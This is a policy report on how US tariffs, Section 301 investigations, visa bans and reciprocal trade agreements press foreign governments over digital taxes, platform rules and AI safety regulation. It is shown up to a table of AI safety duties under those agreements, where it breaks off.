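# US trade pressure on foreign digital rules and the global spread of AI regulation

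## Background: AI rules, trade pressure and how regulation spreads

Since 2025, the United States has used tariffs, trade agreements, visa bans and its control over technology exports to oppose other countries' digital taxes, online platform laws and, to a lesser extent, artificial intelligence (AI) laws. Most companies that train the most capable AI models are American, so a foreign government that wants to regulate them also has to consider how the US government might respond.

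Suppose a mid-sized country wants a developer in California to run safety tests on a new model before people in that country can use it. The US government objects and threatens a tariff on the country's cars or steel. Carmakers and steelworkers who had no view on AI testing now have a good reason to lobby against it. Can the country's government still regulate?

Something similar has already happened with platform law. Burwell and Propp (2026) report in *Digital sovereignty* that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, came to Brussels in November 2025 and linked a possible agreement on steel and aluminium tariffs to the removal of EU digital regulation. Steelmakers have no part in the dispute over app stores and search engines, but they sell to Americans, so Washington can withhold tariff relief from them. It is less certain whether Washington would do the same over an AI safety test.

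### Who the frontier developers are

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual list is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, all American. China has serious competitors, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and France has Mistral, a smaller company. Google's DeepMind is based in London, but Google itself is based in California.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, binds any provider in the world whose models or systems reach users in the bloc. US firms are the leading suppliers of both, so a foreign law on frontier AI falls mostly on them, even if nobody mentioned nationality while drafting it. Nagrath (2026), a critic of the Act, makes this point in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*.

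A foreign regulator cannot directly enforce its rules on an AI developer in San Francisco, but it controls access to users in its own market. It can fine the developer's local subsidiary or, at the extreme, order the service offline. This threat is stronger when the market is larger, so the EU can demand more than Chile can. But governments also depend on American suppliers, and a government that shuts one out may have no alternative. Burwell and Propp cite a European Parliament estimate that the EU relies on non-EU countries for over 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property.

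### What AI safety rules require

An AI safety rule is a legal duty on a frontier developer to assess severe risks from its models, to report or reduce them, or to submit to inspection. Severe risks are things like help with a biological weapon, a large cyberattack, or a system that its operators can no longer control. The typical duties are these:

1. A threshold, in computing power or in measured capability, that settles which models the rule covers.
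2. A published safety framework, in which the developer commits in advance to how it will test for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them.
3. A risk assessment of each new model, usually before release and again after large changes.
4. External evaluation, i.e. testing by a government institute or private auditor that the developer does not control.
5. Incident reporting, with a deadline for telling the authorities about serious harm, a near miss or the theft of a model.
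6. Inspection powers, which let a regulator demand documents, question staff or examine the model itself.
7. Fines for breaches, sometimes as a share of the company's worldwide revenue.

Few laws contain all seven in full. The AI Act has versions of most of them for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and adds duties. California's SB 53, a 2025 state law, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. It requires large developers to publish a framework and report critical incidents, but does not require an outside audit.

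Some duties are much more burdensome than others. Publishing a framework requires little work, and the leading American developers already do it. External evaluation and inspection are more intrusive because they can bring outsiders close to unreleased models and trade secrets. Testing before release can also delay a developer by weeks in a market where competitors launch every month.

The AI Act covers much more than this list. According to Nagrath, it also sorts AI applications into risk tiers, bans some (e.g. social scoring) and puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. Those provisions deal with how companies and public bodies use AI, and apply to far more firms than the frontier developers. People who complain about the cost of the AI Act may therefore not be objecting to AI safety rules.

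### Taxes, platform rules and AI safety rules

American officials often object to foreign digital taxes and regulation together, but the two have different purposes, and the money and benefits go to different recipients.

| Type of rule | Purpose | Who pays | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital services tax (DST) | Public revenue | Large digital companies, and perhaps their customers through higher prices | The treasury of the country where the users are |
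| Platform rules | Competition, and the removal of illegal or harmful content | The largest platforms, through product changes and fines | Rival firms, business customers and users, mostly within the jurisdiction |
| AI safety rules | Prevention of severe harm | Frontier developers, through testing, disclosure and possible delay | Anyone the harm could reach, including Americans |

A digital services tax (DST) is a tax on the revenue of large digital companies in the country where their users are. António Costa, the president of the European Council, proposed an EU-wide version in November 2026. According to TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*, it would apply to companies with global revenue above €750 million and at least €50 million of it in Europe. Amazon, Meta and Google would be subject to the tax. The US State Department replied that such taxes unfairly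 target American companies and hurt consumers.

The main platform rules are the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) and Digital Services Act (DSA). Under the DMA, the largest platforms must let other services work with theirs and let users take their data elsewhere, and they may not favour their own products in search results or app stores. The DSA imposes duties on platforms over illegal and harmful content. A European app maker gains directly when Apple or Google has to open its app store, so Washington can at least cite a local commercial interest in the DMA.

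Fines make the first two rows harder to tell apart. In July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA (Ingham, 2026, *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*). *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), an opinion piece on the conservative American site Townhall, quotes France's Europe minister, Benjamin Haddad, as calling the roughly $5 billion from another Google fine "a new revenue stream". Remarks like that make it hard to persuade Americans that the penalties exist only to change behaviour.

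AI safety rules look easier to defend on this point. They raise no revenue apart from fines, and few countries have a domestic frontier developer to favour. If a test in Europe catches a dangerous capability before release, Americans benefit as much as Europeans. Local developers below the threshold still gain some advantage, because they avoid costs that their bigger American rivals must bear. Google and Meta also appear in all three rows of the table, so a dispute over search or advertising can easily spread to AI.

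### The two Brussels effects

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread beyond the EU without a treaty. It has two forms, and American pressure affects them differently.

The de facto Brussels effect occurs when companies follow EU rules worldwide because one standard is cheaper than several. It doesn't require other governments to pass laws. For example, Apple switched the iPhone to USB-C charging ports everywhere after an EU law required them. Similarly, an AI developer might write a risk assessment to satisfy the EU and apply the resulting safeguards to the same model in every market.

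The de jure Brussels effect occurs when other governments pass laws modelled on the EU's. *The New Containment Doctrine*, by Nguyen and Luck at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the DMA as a template for such laws. Brazil introduced a digital markets bill in September 2025 with similar provisions on interoperability and data sharing, and India, Japan and the United Kingdom have considered comparable frameworks.

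Nguyen and Luck argue that the administration, unable to remove EU rules at their source, now tries to stop them from spreading. Promises in trade agreements can limit the de jure effect, one country at a time. They do little to limit the de facto effect, which needs only a large EU market and a Commission that enforces its law. To weaken the de facto effect, Washington has to get the EU itself to change its rules or how it enforces them, and it could succeed without repeal. Emily Benson, in CSIS's *U.S.-EU Tech Tensions*, notes that Brussels has refused to rescind the DSA and DMA but has signalled some willingness to soften their enforcement.

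### Trade coercion, or an answer to discrimination

Trade coercion means threatening or imposing economic costs to make another government change a policy. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 regulation, defines it similarly but also requires that the pressure interfere with a legitimate sovereign choice. The July 2026 episode is a fairly pure example. The day after the Google fine, President Trump wrote that the penalties on American technology companies "will be entirely reversed" and suggested a substantial tariff on the EU, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*.

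Threats can also influence governments that were not themselves threatened. A chilling effect occurs when a government drops, delays or weakens a rule because it expects retaliation. This is much harder to observe than a tariff.

The US government would reject the word "coercion". In a February 2025 presidential memorandum, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025), the White House instead accuses foreign governments of extortion and argues that they acted first. It says several enacted DSTs from 2019 onwards to take money from American companies, while others wrote digital regulations that burden American firms more than their own. It therefore presents tariffs as "responsive actions" that correct an imbalance. The administration also objects on free speech grounds because it believes European content rules push American platforms to suppress lawful political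 opinion.

This complaint has some basis. Burwell and Propp note that some EU policymakers, including the German MEP Andreas Schwab, said openly early on that they wanted to counter the dominance of US firms. The complaint also extends beyond Trump. Benson describes a longstanding view in both American parties that EU regulation of US technology companies is inherently discriminatory.

America's trading partners see US pressure on their digital rules as interference with domestic law. They argue that a company must follow the rules of the countries where it sells, and that large American firms carry more duties because they are large. Benson's own evidence gives them some support, since the EU has also investigated AliExpress, Shein, Temu and TikTok, which all have Chinese roots. Burwell and Propp report that when Trump threatened tariffs over digital rules in August 2025, the Commission,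 France and Germany called the threat a violation of Europe's sovereignty.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a neutrally worded rule is discriminatory if nearly everyone it binds is American. Trade law recognises discrimination in effect as well as in wording, so the American argument has some merit. It is weaker where no local competitor gains, as is mostly the case in frontier AI. But the memorandum covers more than discrimination. Trump also told officials to consider foreign regulations that "could inhibit the growth or intended operation" of US companies, and practices that could put their intellectual property at risk. A safety test that treated all companies equally could still count as inhibiting growth or operation if it delayed a launch, and an inspection of the model could count as putting intellectual property at risk.

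### Chronology, February 2025 to December 2026

- 21 February 2025: Trump signs the memorandum on foreign digital taxes and regulation.
- March 2025: The US Trade Representative (USTR), the president's chief trade official, lists the DMA and DSA as trade barriers.
- 29 June 2025: Canada abandons its DST, two days after Trump breaks off trade talks over it.
- July 2025: The US and the EU agree a trade deal.
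- 2 August 2025: The AI Act's duties for GPAI models begin to apply.
- 25 August 2025: Trump threatens tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or regulations.
- 26 October 2025: Malaysia and Cambodia sign Agreements on Reciprocal Trade (ARTs), which exchange tariff relief for commitments that include digital policy.
- November 2025: South Korea and the US pledge that American firms will not face discrimination in digital rules.
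- December 2025: The State Department announces visa bans on five Europeans over digital regulation; CSIS dates them to January 2026.
- 20 February 2026: The Supreme Court strikes down Trump's emergency-powers tariffs. A temporary 10% global tariff follows, according to Mondaq's *Administration Announces New Section 301 Investigations* (2026).
- 11–12 March 2026: USTR opens investigations into manufacturing overcapacity and forced labour under Section 301, a law that allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices.
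- 26 June 2026: Trump threatens a 100% tariff on EU countries that plan new DSTs, the subject of Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.
- 23 July 2026: The European Commission fines Google €890 million.
- 24 July 2026: Trump announces a Section 301 investigation of the EU over technology fines. Separate forced-labour tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on 60 trading partners take effect.
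- November 2026: Democrats win a congressional majority in the midterm elections.
- 22 November 2026: Politico reports that USTR is preparing investigations of digital rules in the EU, South Korea and Australia, a story relayed in SBS's *트럼프 행정부, 한국·EU·호주 디지털 규제 무역법 301조 조사 검토*.
- 25 November 2026: USTR (2026) rules against 14 economies over manufacturing overcapacity. The proposed tariffs run up to 15% for the EU, Japan and South Korea, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026).
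- 28 November 2026: The EU investigation that Trump announced in July has still not formally begun, to judge from the Townhall piece urging him to open it.
- 3 December 2026: The overcapacity proposal for the EU appears in the Federal Register, with a hearing due on 25 January 2027, according to the German investor site aktiencheck's *US-Zölle auf die EU*.

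## The American tools of trade pressure

The US Constitution gives Congress the power over tariffs, so a president can put a tariff on a country over its digital rules only if a statute permits it. Congress has given presidents parts of this power in several laws, each with its own conditions. Until February 2026, Trump relied mainly on the law with the loosest conditions, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency.

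### Emergency powers and what replaced them

Trump interpreted IEEPA as letting him impose a tariff on any country, at any rate, within days, which made his threats over digital rules credible. In August 2025 he threatened "substantial" tariffs (quoted in Transport Topics) on countries with digital taxes, and extended the threat to digital laws and regulations of any kind. He named no country and set no deadline, so governments still drafting laws also had reason to worry.

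On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in dissent that the ruling "might not substantially constrain a President's ability to order tariffs going forward", since other statutes could justify most of the same tariffs. Hunton (2026), a law firm, quotes this passage and argues that the administration has since done what he described. Trump first put a 10% tariff on most imports under Section 122 of the Trade Act. While that tariff was in force, USTR opened Section 301 investigations, which it had said would address "many of the issues at the heart of the President's reciprocal tariff program", according to another firm, Thompson Hine (2026).

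| Law | Ground for a tariff | What must happen first | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA (1977) | National emergency with a foreign cause | A presidential declaration | No cap on the rate, until the Court ruled out tariffs |
| Section 122, Trade Act of 1974 | Serious balance-of-payments trouble | A presidential proclamation | 15%, for 150 days unless Congress extends it; normally the same for all countries |
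| Section 232, Trade Expansion Act of 1962 | Imports of a product threaten national security | A Commerce Department investigation of up to 270 days | No cap on the rate, but only for the products concerned |
| Section 301, Trade Act of 1974 | Unfair foreign practice that burdens US commerce | A USTR investigation | No cap on the rate, but USTR must make findings about the practice |

Section 301 fits a complaint about a foreign digital rule best. Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930 might also fit, since it allows tariffs of up to 50% on countries that discriminate against American commerce, but presidents have barely used it in ninety years. Section 232 does not fit, because a platform law is not an import, but its tariffs can still matter in a bargain. They already cover steel, aluminium, cars, semiconductors and other goods, and the president can lower them by proclamation. Lutnick used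 them this way in Brussels when he made an offer linking steel and aluminium to digital rules.

In June 2026, Trump threatened a 100% tariff over new digital services taxes, but in February he had lost the power to impose one immediately. Section 122 tariffs were capped at 15% and about to expire. Section 301 allowed a 100% tariff, but only after an investigation of those taxes. The EU-wide tax that Costa proposed in November still has supporters, including France, Denmark, Spain and Italy, according to LB.ua's *Трамп застеріг ЄС від запровадження загальноєвропейського податку для технологічних гігантів* (2026).

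### How a Section 301 case works

1. Opening. A company or trade association can petition USTR, which has 45 days to decide whether to investigate. USTR can also start a case itself, as it did over manufacturing overcapacity on 11 March 2026. It then publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigations* (2026) appeared there six days after the overcapacity cases began.
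2. Consultation. USTR asks the foreign government for talks when the case opens. If the complaint is that a country broke a trade agreement, USTR must normally use that agreement's dispute procedure as well.
3. Comments and hearing. Companies, foreign governments and anyone else with an interest can give evidence. The overcapacity hearings in May 2026 lasted four days and drew nearly 140 witnesses, alongside more than 1,070 written comments, according to Sheppard's *Capacity For More Tariffs?* (2026).
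4. Determination. USTR generally has 12 months to decide whether the practice is unfair in one of the senses that the Act recognises, and whether it burdens or restricts US commerce. The Act counts services and foreign investment as commerce, so a burden on Google qualifies as readily as one on a carmaker.
5. Remedy. USTR proposes a response, usually takes a second round of comments and then decides. It has 30 days to put its decision into effect, but can wait up to 180 days more if talks are making progress.

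Section 301 measures can last for years. The tariffs Trump imposed on $370 billion of Chinese imports in his first term were still in place in 2026 (Kelley Drye, *USTR Launches Broad Section 301 Investigations Regarding Excess Capacity in Manufacturing Sectors*, 2026).

The Act defines an "unreasonable" practice as one that is "unfair and inequitable", even if it violates no international right of the United States. A "discriminatory" practice includes one that denies American goods, services or investors the treatment a country gives its own firms or those of other countries. USTR, rather than an international panel, applies both definitions, and it has read the second broadly. In 2019 it found that France's digital services tax discriminated against American companies, partly because the companies above its revenue thresholds were mostly American, although the tax named no nationality.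 USTR then prepared 25% tariffs on about $1.3 billion of French goods, including cosmetics and handbags, and later suspended them.

USTR could argue that a computing threshold for AI safety rules, such as the EU's, discriminates against American companies. But it would not have to prove discrimination. It could call a mandatory test before release "unreasonable" and act against a country that tested every developer in the same way.

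Besides imposing tariffs, USTR can suspend the benefits of a trade agreement, charge fees on a country's services or restrict them, and limit or refuse the licences that foreign service companies need in the US. Congress allowed USTR to act against any goods or sector, even those unrelated to the offence. A dispute over model testing could therefore lead to a tariff on wine or a fee on consulting services.

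### What became slower, and what did not

In June 2025 Canada gave up its digital services tax two days after Trump broke off trade talks. Pressure under Section 301 takes months. In the quickest recent case, USTR opened a forced-labour investigation on 12 March 2026 that led to tariffs on 60 economies by 24 July, about four and a half months later. The overcapacity cases took more than eight months to reach a determination, and Cassidy Levy Kent's *USTR Proposes Additional Section 301 Tariffs On 13 Countries* (2026) gives 2027 as the earliest start for the tariffs.

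A government planning an AI safety rule can use those months to negotiate, look for allies, or wait to see whether USTR opens a case. It also gets a written accusation to answer. But exporters may start lobbying as soon as Trump posts a threat, and the delay is not guaranteed. If USTR decides that a case requires "expeditious action", the Act lets it make its determination first and hear from the public afterwards.

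The courts could slow things further. Importers have challenged the forced-labour tariffs at the Court of International Trade, where three judges heard the case on 30 September 2026 and had not ruled by late November. The plaintiffs argue, among other things, that USTR made no findings about individual countries, according to Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026). If they win, USTR will find it much harder to act against dozens of countries at once. In the overcapacity cases, USTR wrote a separate notice and findings for each economy, which should make those tariffs easier to defend. Hunton thinks the investigations and hearings give the new tariffs a more durable legal footing than the emergency ones had. Governments may therefore get more warning of a tariff than in 2025 but have less hope that a court will remove it.

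### The investigation of the EU that Trump announced

A Section 301 case against EU platform law had been proposed before the Google fine of 23 July 2026. In June, *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (Broadbent, Balbontin and colleagues, 2026) proposed one for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies. Two days before the fine, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of Congress were asking for an investigation of both the DMA and the DSA.

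Trump's post on 24 July described the investigation as immediate, but to open a case under the Act, USTR has to decide to initiate one and publish a notice. It seems not to have done so by the end of November. Politico reported that month that USTR was preparing a digital investigation of the EU, which would make little sense if one had been running since July. In the Townhall column of 28 November, John Czwartacki, an official in Trump's first administration, was still urging Trump to initiate the investigation formally. This evidence is indirect, and the Federal Register would settle the question.

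USTR announced a case but did not open it, so the announcement worked as a threat rather than a legal step. USTR may not have wanted to endanger talks that were already under way. ITIF quotes its head, Jamieson Greer, as saying in April 2026 that the US was discussing the DMA with the Commission "really for the first time ever". USTR may also have wanted to avoid the obligations of an opened case, which starts a 12-month clock and requires it to produce findings that a court can examine.

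Trump promised that the fines would be reversed, but no American trade law could do that. The Commission would have to withdraw them or an EU court would have to annul them. In a restrained public response, Google's spokesperson said that the company had worked hard to comply with the DMA and appreciated the administration's engagement (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

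### The overcapacity tariffs and their "unsatisfactory" clause

On their face, the proposals of 25 November 2026 do not concern digital rules. USTR found that 14 economies, which by Hunton's figure account for about 65% of all GDP outside the US, support more manufacturing than market conditions would justify. The proposed tariffs are much broader than that finding because they would apply to all goods that USTR does not exempt.

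For most partners, the rates equal the emergency tariffs that the Court struck down or come within two percentage points of them. A second rate for 11 of the 14 economies is new. USTR would consider it for ten of them if "ongoing consultations and existing commitments" prove unsatisfactory, and for China if talks fail to resolve the complaint. The table combines figures from Crowell & Moring and Hunton.

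| Economy | Proposed rate | Higher alternative | Rate with a new agreement | Former emergency tariff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Japan, Switzerland | 15% | 20% | – | 15% |
| South Korea | 15% | 25% | – | 15% |
| Taiwan | 15% | 25% | – | 20% |
| Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand | 18% | 25% | – | 19% |
| Bangladesh | 18% | 20% | – | 20% |
| China | 20% | 40% | – | 20% |
| India | 25% | – | 17% | 25% |
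| Singapore | 20% | – | 10% | 10% |
| Vietnam | 35% | – | 20% | 20% |

These tariff rates are mostly ceilings that include the duties an importer already pays. Wiley Rein's *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations And Proposes New Tariffs* (2026) gives the example of a European product subject to a 5% ordinary duty and a 5% forced-labour tariff. The new measure would add 5 points, for a total of 15%. If USTR chose the 20% rate and calculated it in the same way, the total would rise to 20%. That would hurt, but it is far below the 100% that Trump threatened in June.

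For every economy except China, the proposals also exempt goods that already face Section 232 tariffs. USTR's case against South Korea concerns cars, semiconductors and petrochemicals, yet cars and many chips would be exempt from the resulting tariff. Its case against the EU concerns cars, chemicals and pharmaceuticals, but cars and patented medicines would be exempt. Hunton calls the proposals the administration's main vehicle for restoring broad tariffs, and the mismatch between USTR's findings and the goods covered supports that reading. The exemptions also limit how much the higher rates could hurt South Korea's and the EU's best-known exporters.

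The "existing commitments" may include digital ones, since both the EU and South Korea have made some. Greer said in December 2025 that the EU deal contains "language about no discrimination against US digital actors", according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025). He was complaining about the EU's follow-through, days after the Commission had fined X, Elon Musk's social network, under the DSA. South Korea made a similar pledge in November 2025. In April 2026 Greer told a congressional committee that he hoped for "outcomes" on digital regulation from South Korea, Australia and the EU, as The Korea Times (2026) reported.

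As Crowell & Moring summarise it, the condition in the November proposals is not limited to a particular kind of commitment, so USTR could probably cite a digital dispute as a reason for the higher rate, though it has not said it would. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. takes aim at Korea’s chip expansion* instead connects the 25% rate with Seoul's pledge to invest $350 billion in the US, and notes that USTR did not explain why Korea's alternative rate is higher than Japan's. The Korea Times' *Korea challenges US claims of state-led manufacturing overcapacity* (2026) reports that the Korean industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, said Washington had reaffirmed that it would respect the bilateral deal.

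Europe may soon provide a test. In November, according to Czwartacki, a European Parliament committee took up changes to the proposed Digital Networks Act that could let telecom companies charge American platforms "network usage fees". The EU had promised in its 2025 deal not to introduce such fees. If the fees became law, Greer could cite a specific broken promise, which would be harder with a DMA fine.

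A tariff increase on those grounds would be open to legal challenge, because the Act directs USTR to seek the end of the practice it investigated. That practice is overcapacity, and a fee on Netflix is a separate matter. But USTR would not have to admit those grounds. It could describe the consultations as unsatisfactory in general terms, and because it is inviting comments on both rates at once, it could adopt the higher one without a second investigation. This would restore some of the speed that Trump lost in February, at least for increases up to the higher rate. Comments close on 5 January 2027.

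### Visas, named companies and the EU's own courts

The United States can also apply pressure without using trade law. On 23 December 2025 the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor lawful speech. The best known was Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA. The other four came from private organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Immigration law lets the secretary of state exclude a foreigner on foreign policy grounds without a hearing or a comment period, and unlike a tariff, a ban does not raise costs for importers. It has little effect on a government, but it can hurt officials and researchers who work with Americans or have family in the United States. The stated ground, censorship, would be difficult to extend to rules that require testing whether AI models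 help with biological weapons.

European service companies are another target. On 16 December 2025 USTR threatened to use "every tool at its disposal" if the EU kept restricting American service providers, and mentioned "fees or restrictions on foreign services". The statement, which *Trump Administration Threatens Retaliation Over EU's DMA and DSA Enforcement* (2025) reproduces, extended the warning to countries that adopted an "EU-style strategy", so it was also aimed at the spread of EU rules. USTR named companies that do well in the American market, including SAP, Siemens, Spotify, DHL and Mistral. Because Mistral is on the list, Europe's main AI developer could lose its American customers in a dispute over platform rules.

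Czwartacki would go further, suggesting that the Pentagon reconsider contracts with SAP, Siemens, Publicis and Accenture, and that the telecom regulator revisit the approvals behind Deutsche Telekom's majority stake in T-Mobile. These are a columnist's ideas, not government policy. Revisiting the approvals would need a legal basis outside Section 301, which can restrict a licence only if an agency grants it, or is still reviewing it, after a case has begun.

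In September 2026 the US Justice Department also applied to the EU's General Court to support X's challenge to a €120 million EU fine, according to Lee, in *US government seeks to join Elon Musk in challenge against EU’s fine*. The department argued that the Commission was trying to regulate companies outside its jurisdiction. This is hard to call coercion, since European judges will decide the case under European law. It is also one of the few American moves that could help annul a fine. If the jurisdiction argument succeeded, AI developers without European offices would surely try it against the AI Act.

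### Is Section 301 the right answer to EU rules?

Writing for ITIF, Broadbent and colleagues argue that the DMA is a discriminatory, "extractive" regime aimed at America's largest technology companies. They point out that two earlier rounds of transatlantic talks, first on a trade and investment treaty and then in a joint trade and technology council, failed after many meetings. They would still prefer to negotiate, and they treat Section 301 as a last resort that allows remedies other than tariffs.

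US firms make up six of the seven companies and run 23 of the 24 services that the DMA covers, according to CCIA's *State of Play on Key Digital Trade Barriers* (2025), a paper from a technology lobby group. The six include Booking, which has an American parent but runs its travel site from Amsterdam. CCIA also estimates that EU digital regulation could cost American firms up to $2.2 trillion by 2030. That figure is an upper bound from an interested party, and it covers far more than the DMA. USTR would need better evidence to show how much a particular rule burdens US commerce. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has already criticized the statistics behind the overcapacity cases, including USTR's benchmark that factories should run at 80% of capacity.

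Someone who thinks the DMA is a bad law can still oppose using tariffs against it. American importers pay the tariffs and pass on at least part of the cost, while the European exporters who lose sales have no say over app store rules. The Commission cannot repeal the DMA on its own, because that takes a vote of the European Parliament and the member states. At most it can enforce the law more gently, and a public threat from Trump makes this harder to do without appearing to give in.

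Fees on services would be better targeted, but they carry a different risk. The US sells more services to the EU than it buys, and American cloud, software and AI companies earn a good part of that revenue. If Washington restricted SAP and Mistral, the EU could use its Anti-Coercion Instrument to restrict American providers in return, and the companies the policy is meant to protect would have the most to lose.

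## What the new trade agreements forbid

The United States usually threatens tariffs over a rule that a foreign government has already adopted or proposed. Since October 2025 it has also used tariff talks to obtain promises about rules that do not exist yet. The firmest of these promises are in the Agreements on Reciprocal Trade (ARTs), which grant tariff relief in return. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), by the technology lobby group CCIA, compares the digital clauses of ten such agreements. None of the clauses discussed below mentions AI, which the United States has addressed with some partners in separate Technology Prosperity Deals. The clauses' effect on AI safety rules therefore depends on how broadly one reads words like "discriminate" and "technology".

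### Which agreements exist, and which are in force

By early March 2026 the US had signed ARTs with eight partners, according to Opportimes' *The 8 Trade Reconciliation Agreements (ART) signed by the United States* (2026): Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Malaysia and Taiwan. Ecuador and Jordan had also signed by August. Thailand will probably be next. Trump and the Thai prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, announced on 17 November that they had substantially concluded negotiations, but both countries must still finish their internal procedures before signing, according to Newsroom America's *US and Thailand Say Trade Talks 'Substantially Complete'* (2026).

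The EU, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and several others have only frameworks or similar deals. India also has a framework, but it and Vietnam were still negotiating final agreements in late November (*Status of Asian nations' trade talks with Trump*, 2026). EU governments gave their final approval to the tariff deal with Washington in June (*EU-US trade deal to take effect before Trump deadline*, The Straits Times, 2026). Two months later, CCIA still classed the EU's deal as a framework for future negotiations and only the ARTs as binding. So the EU and South Korea, which already have general AI laws, have made political promises about digital rules. The binding promises come mostly from countries with less power to make demands of a frontier developer.

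An ART enters into force only after both sides complete their domestic procedures and notify each other. Some agreements then add a waiting period, the longest being Indonesia's 90 days. Malaysia had not ratified its agreement by late November 2026, according to VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%*. Argentina's was awaiting a vote in Congress in October. Bangladesh's was not in force in May, when the Almond Board of California's *Trade Agreement Updates Tariffs* (2026) listed it as signed only. CCIA gives no date of entry into force for any of the ten agreements, so it is safer to treat the other seven as signed texts than as law in operation.

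The Supreme Court's ruling of February 2026 removed much of what the partners had received in return. The Malaysian agreement, reproduced by The American Presidency Project, committed the US to "a revised reciprocal tariff rate", which was among the tariffs the Court struck down. Malaysia's later conduct suggests that it did not leave the agreement, although some reports after the ruling, including WTO Center's *Malaysia is the first country to cancel the US tariff agreement*, said it had. In June the pact was unratified rather than cancelled, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026). In November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, was still insisting that Washington honour the 19% tariff rate it had promised.

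Argentina reopened its agreement to preserve it. US officials had pressed Argentina in August to move ahead with ratification, according to iProfesional's *Acuerdo con Estados Unidos*. In October the two governments signed an amendment that deletes the references to the tariffs the Court struck down and keeps "most favoured nation" tariff treatment for Argentine goods (Swissinfo's *Argentina y EE.UU. firman una enmienda a su acuerdo sobre comercio*). Nothing in that account suggests that Argentina also renegotiated its digital commitments. No partner appears to have formally withdrawn.

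### The digital clauses

| Subject | What the partner promises | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Digital services taxes | No tax that discriminates against US companies "in law or in fact" | In all ten |
| Digital services | No "measures that discriminate" against US digital services or products distributed digitally | In all ten, but Bangladesh's covers only digital products |
| Services in general | No new barriers that treat US suppliers worse than domestic or other foreign ones | Absent for El Salvador and Guatemala; other wording for Bangladesh, Ecuador and Malaysia |
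| Data | Free transfer "across trusted borders" for business | In eight; Argentina and Bangladesh make other data commitments |
| Source code and technology | No forced access to "source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition for doing business | In all ten, with an exception for regulators and courts |

The phrase "in law or in fact" appears only in the tax clause. This matters for AI because even neutrally worded AI rules bind mostly American companies.

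Malaysia attached a footnote to its promise on digital services: "For greater certainty, Malaysia has the right to regulate in the public interest." Treaty drafters normally use "for greater certainty" to clarify what a clause already means, not to create an exception. The footnote would help Malaysia argue that a safety test serves a public purpose and so does not discriminate. It probably would not excuse a rule that singled out American firms.

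Cambodia's agreement has no such footnote, but its source-code clause still lets a regulator or court demand code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", if it guards against leaks. All ten agreements have this exception, so Malaysia has both the footnote and the exception. Malaysia also kept the right to require access to software used in critical infrastructure, and to require changes to source code needed to comply with its laws.

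Cambodia also conceded more than any other country on digital competition law, promising not to introduce a regime that "unreasonably or unjustifiably restricts U.S. commerce". The wording resembles Section 301, and the United States would not have to show discrimination to claim a breach. The promise covers only competition law, so it does not apply to AI safety tests, but American negotiators could ask for the same wording on AI in a future deal.

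Malaysia also agreed to consult Washington before it signs certain new digital trade agreements with other countries. The United States may terminate its ART with Jordan if Jordan enters into such an agreement with a country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". Washington would presumably decide which countries those are, and China is the obvious candidate. Some digital trade agreements deal with AI governance, including the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement that Singapore, Chile and New Zealand signed in 2020. The clauses could therefore discourage a country from joining such an agreement with partners Washington objects to, whatever the agreement contains. An arrangement between governments to share the results of model tests is probably not a digital trade agreement, so the clauses would probably not cover it.

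### AI safety duties under these clauses

No court or panel has applied the ARTs to an AI safety rule. The ratings below are interpretations of the wording that most of the ten agreements share.

| Duty | Likely American objection | Best defence | Risk of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Only American firms meet it | It names no nationality and favours no local rival | Moderate |
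| Published safety framework | It reveals proprietary knowledge | The developer can leave out its secrets | Low |
| Risk assessment | It delays a launch | The developer does it in-house and hands over no technology | Low |
| External evaluation | Outsiders get access as a condition of release | Evaluators only send the model prompts | Low for prompts, high for model weights |
| Incident reporting | Reports contain trade secrets | The duty concerns a specific event, and the regulator keeps the details confidential | Low |
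| Inspection | The regulator demands code or weights | The exception for specific inspections | Low for code, uncertain for weights |
| Fines | The regulator pursues only American firms | A record of equal enforcement | Depends on the record |

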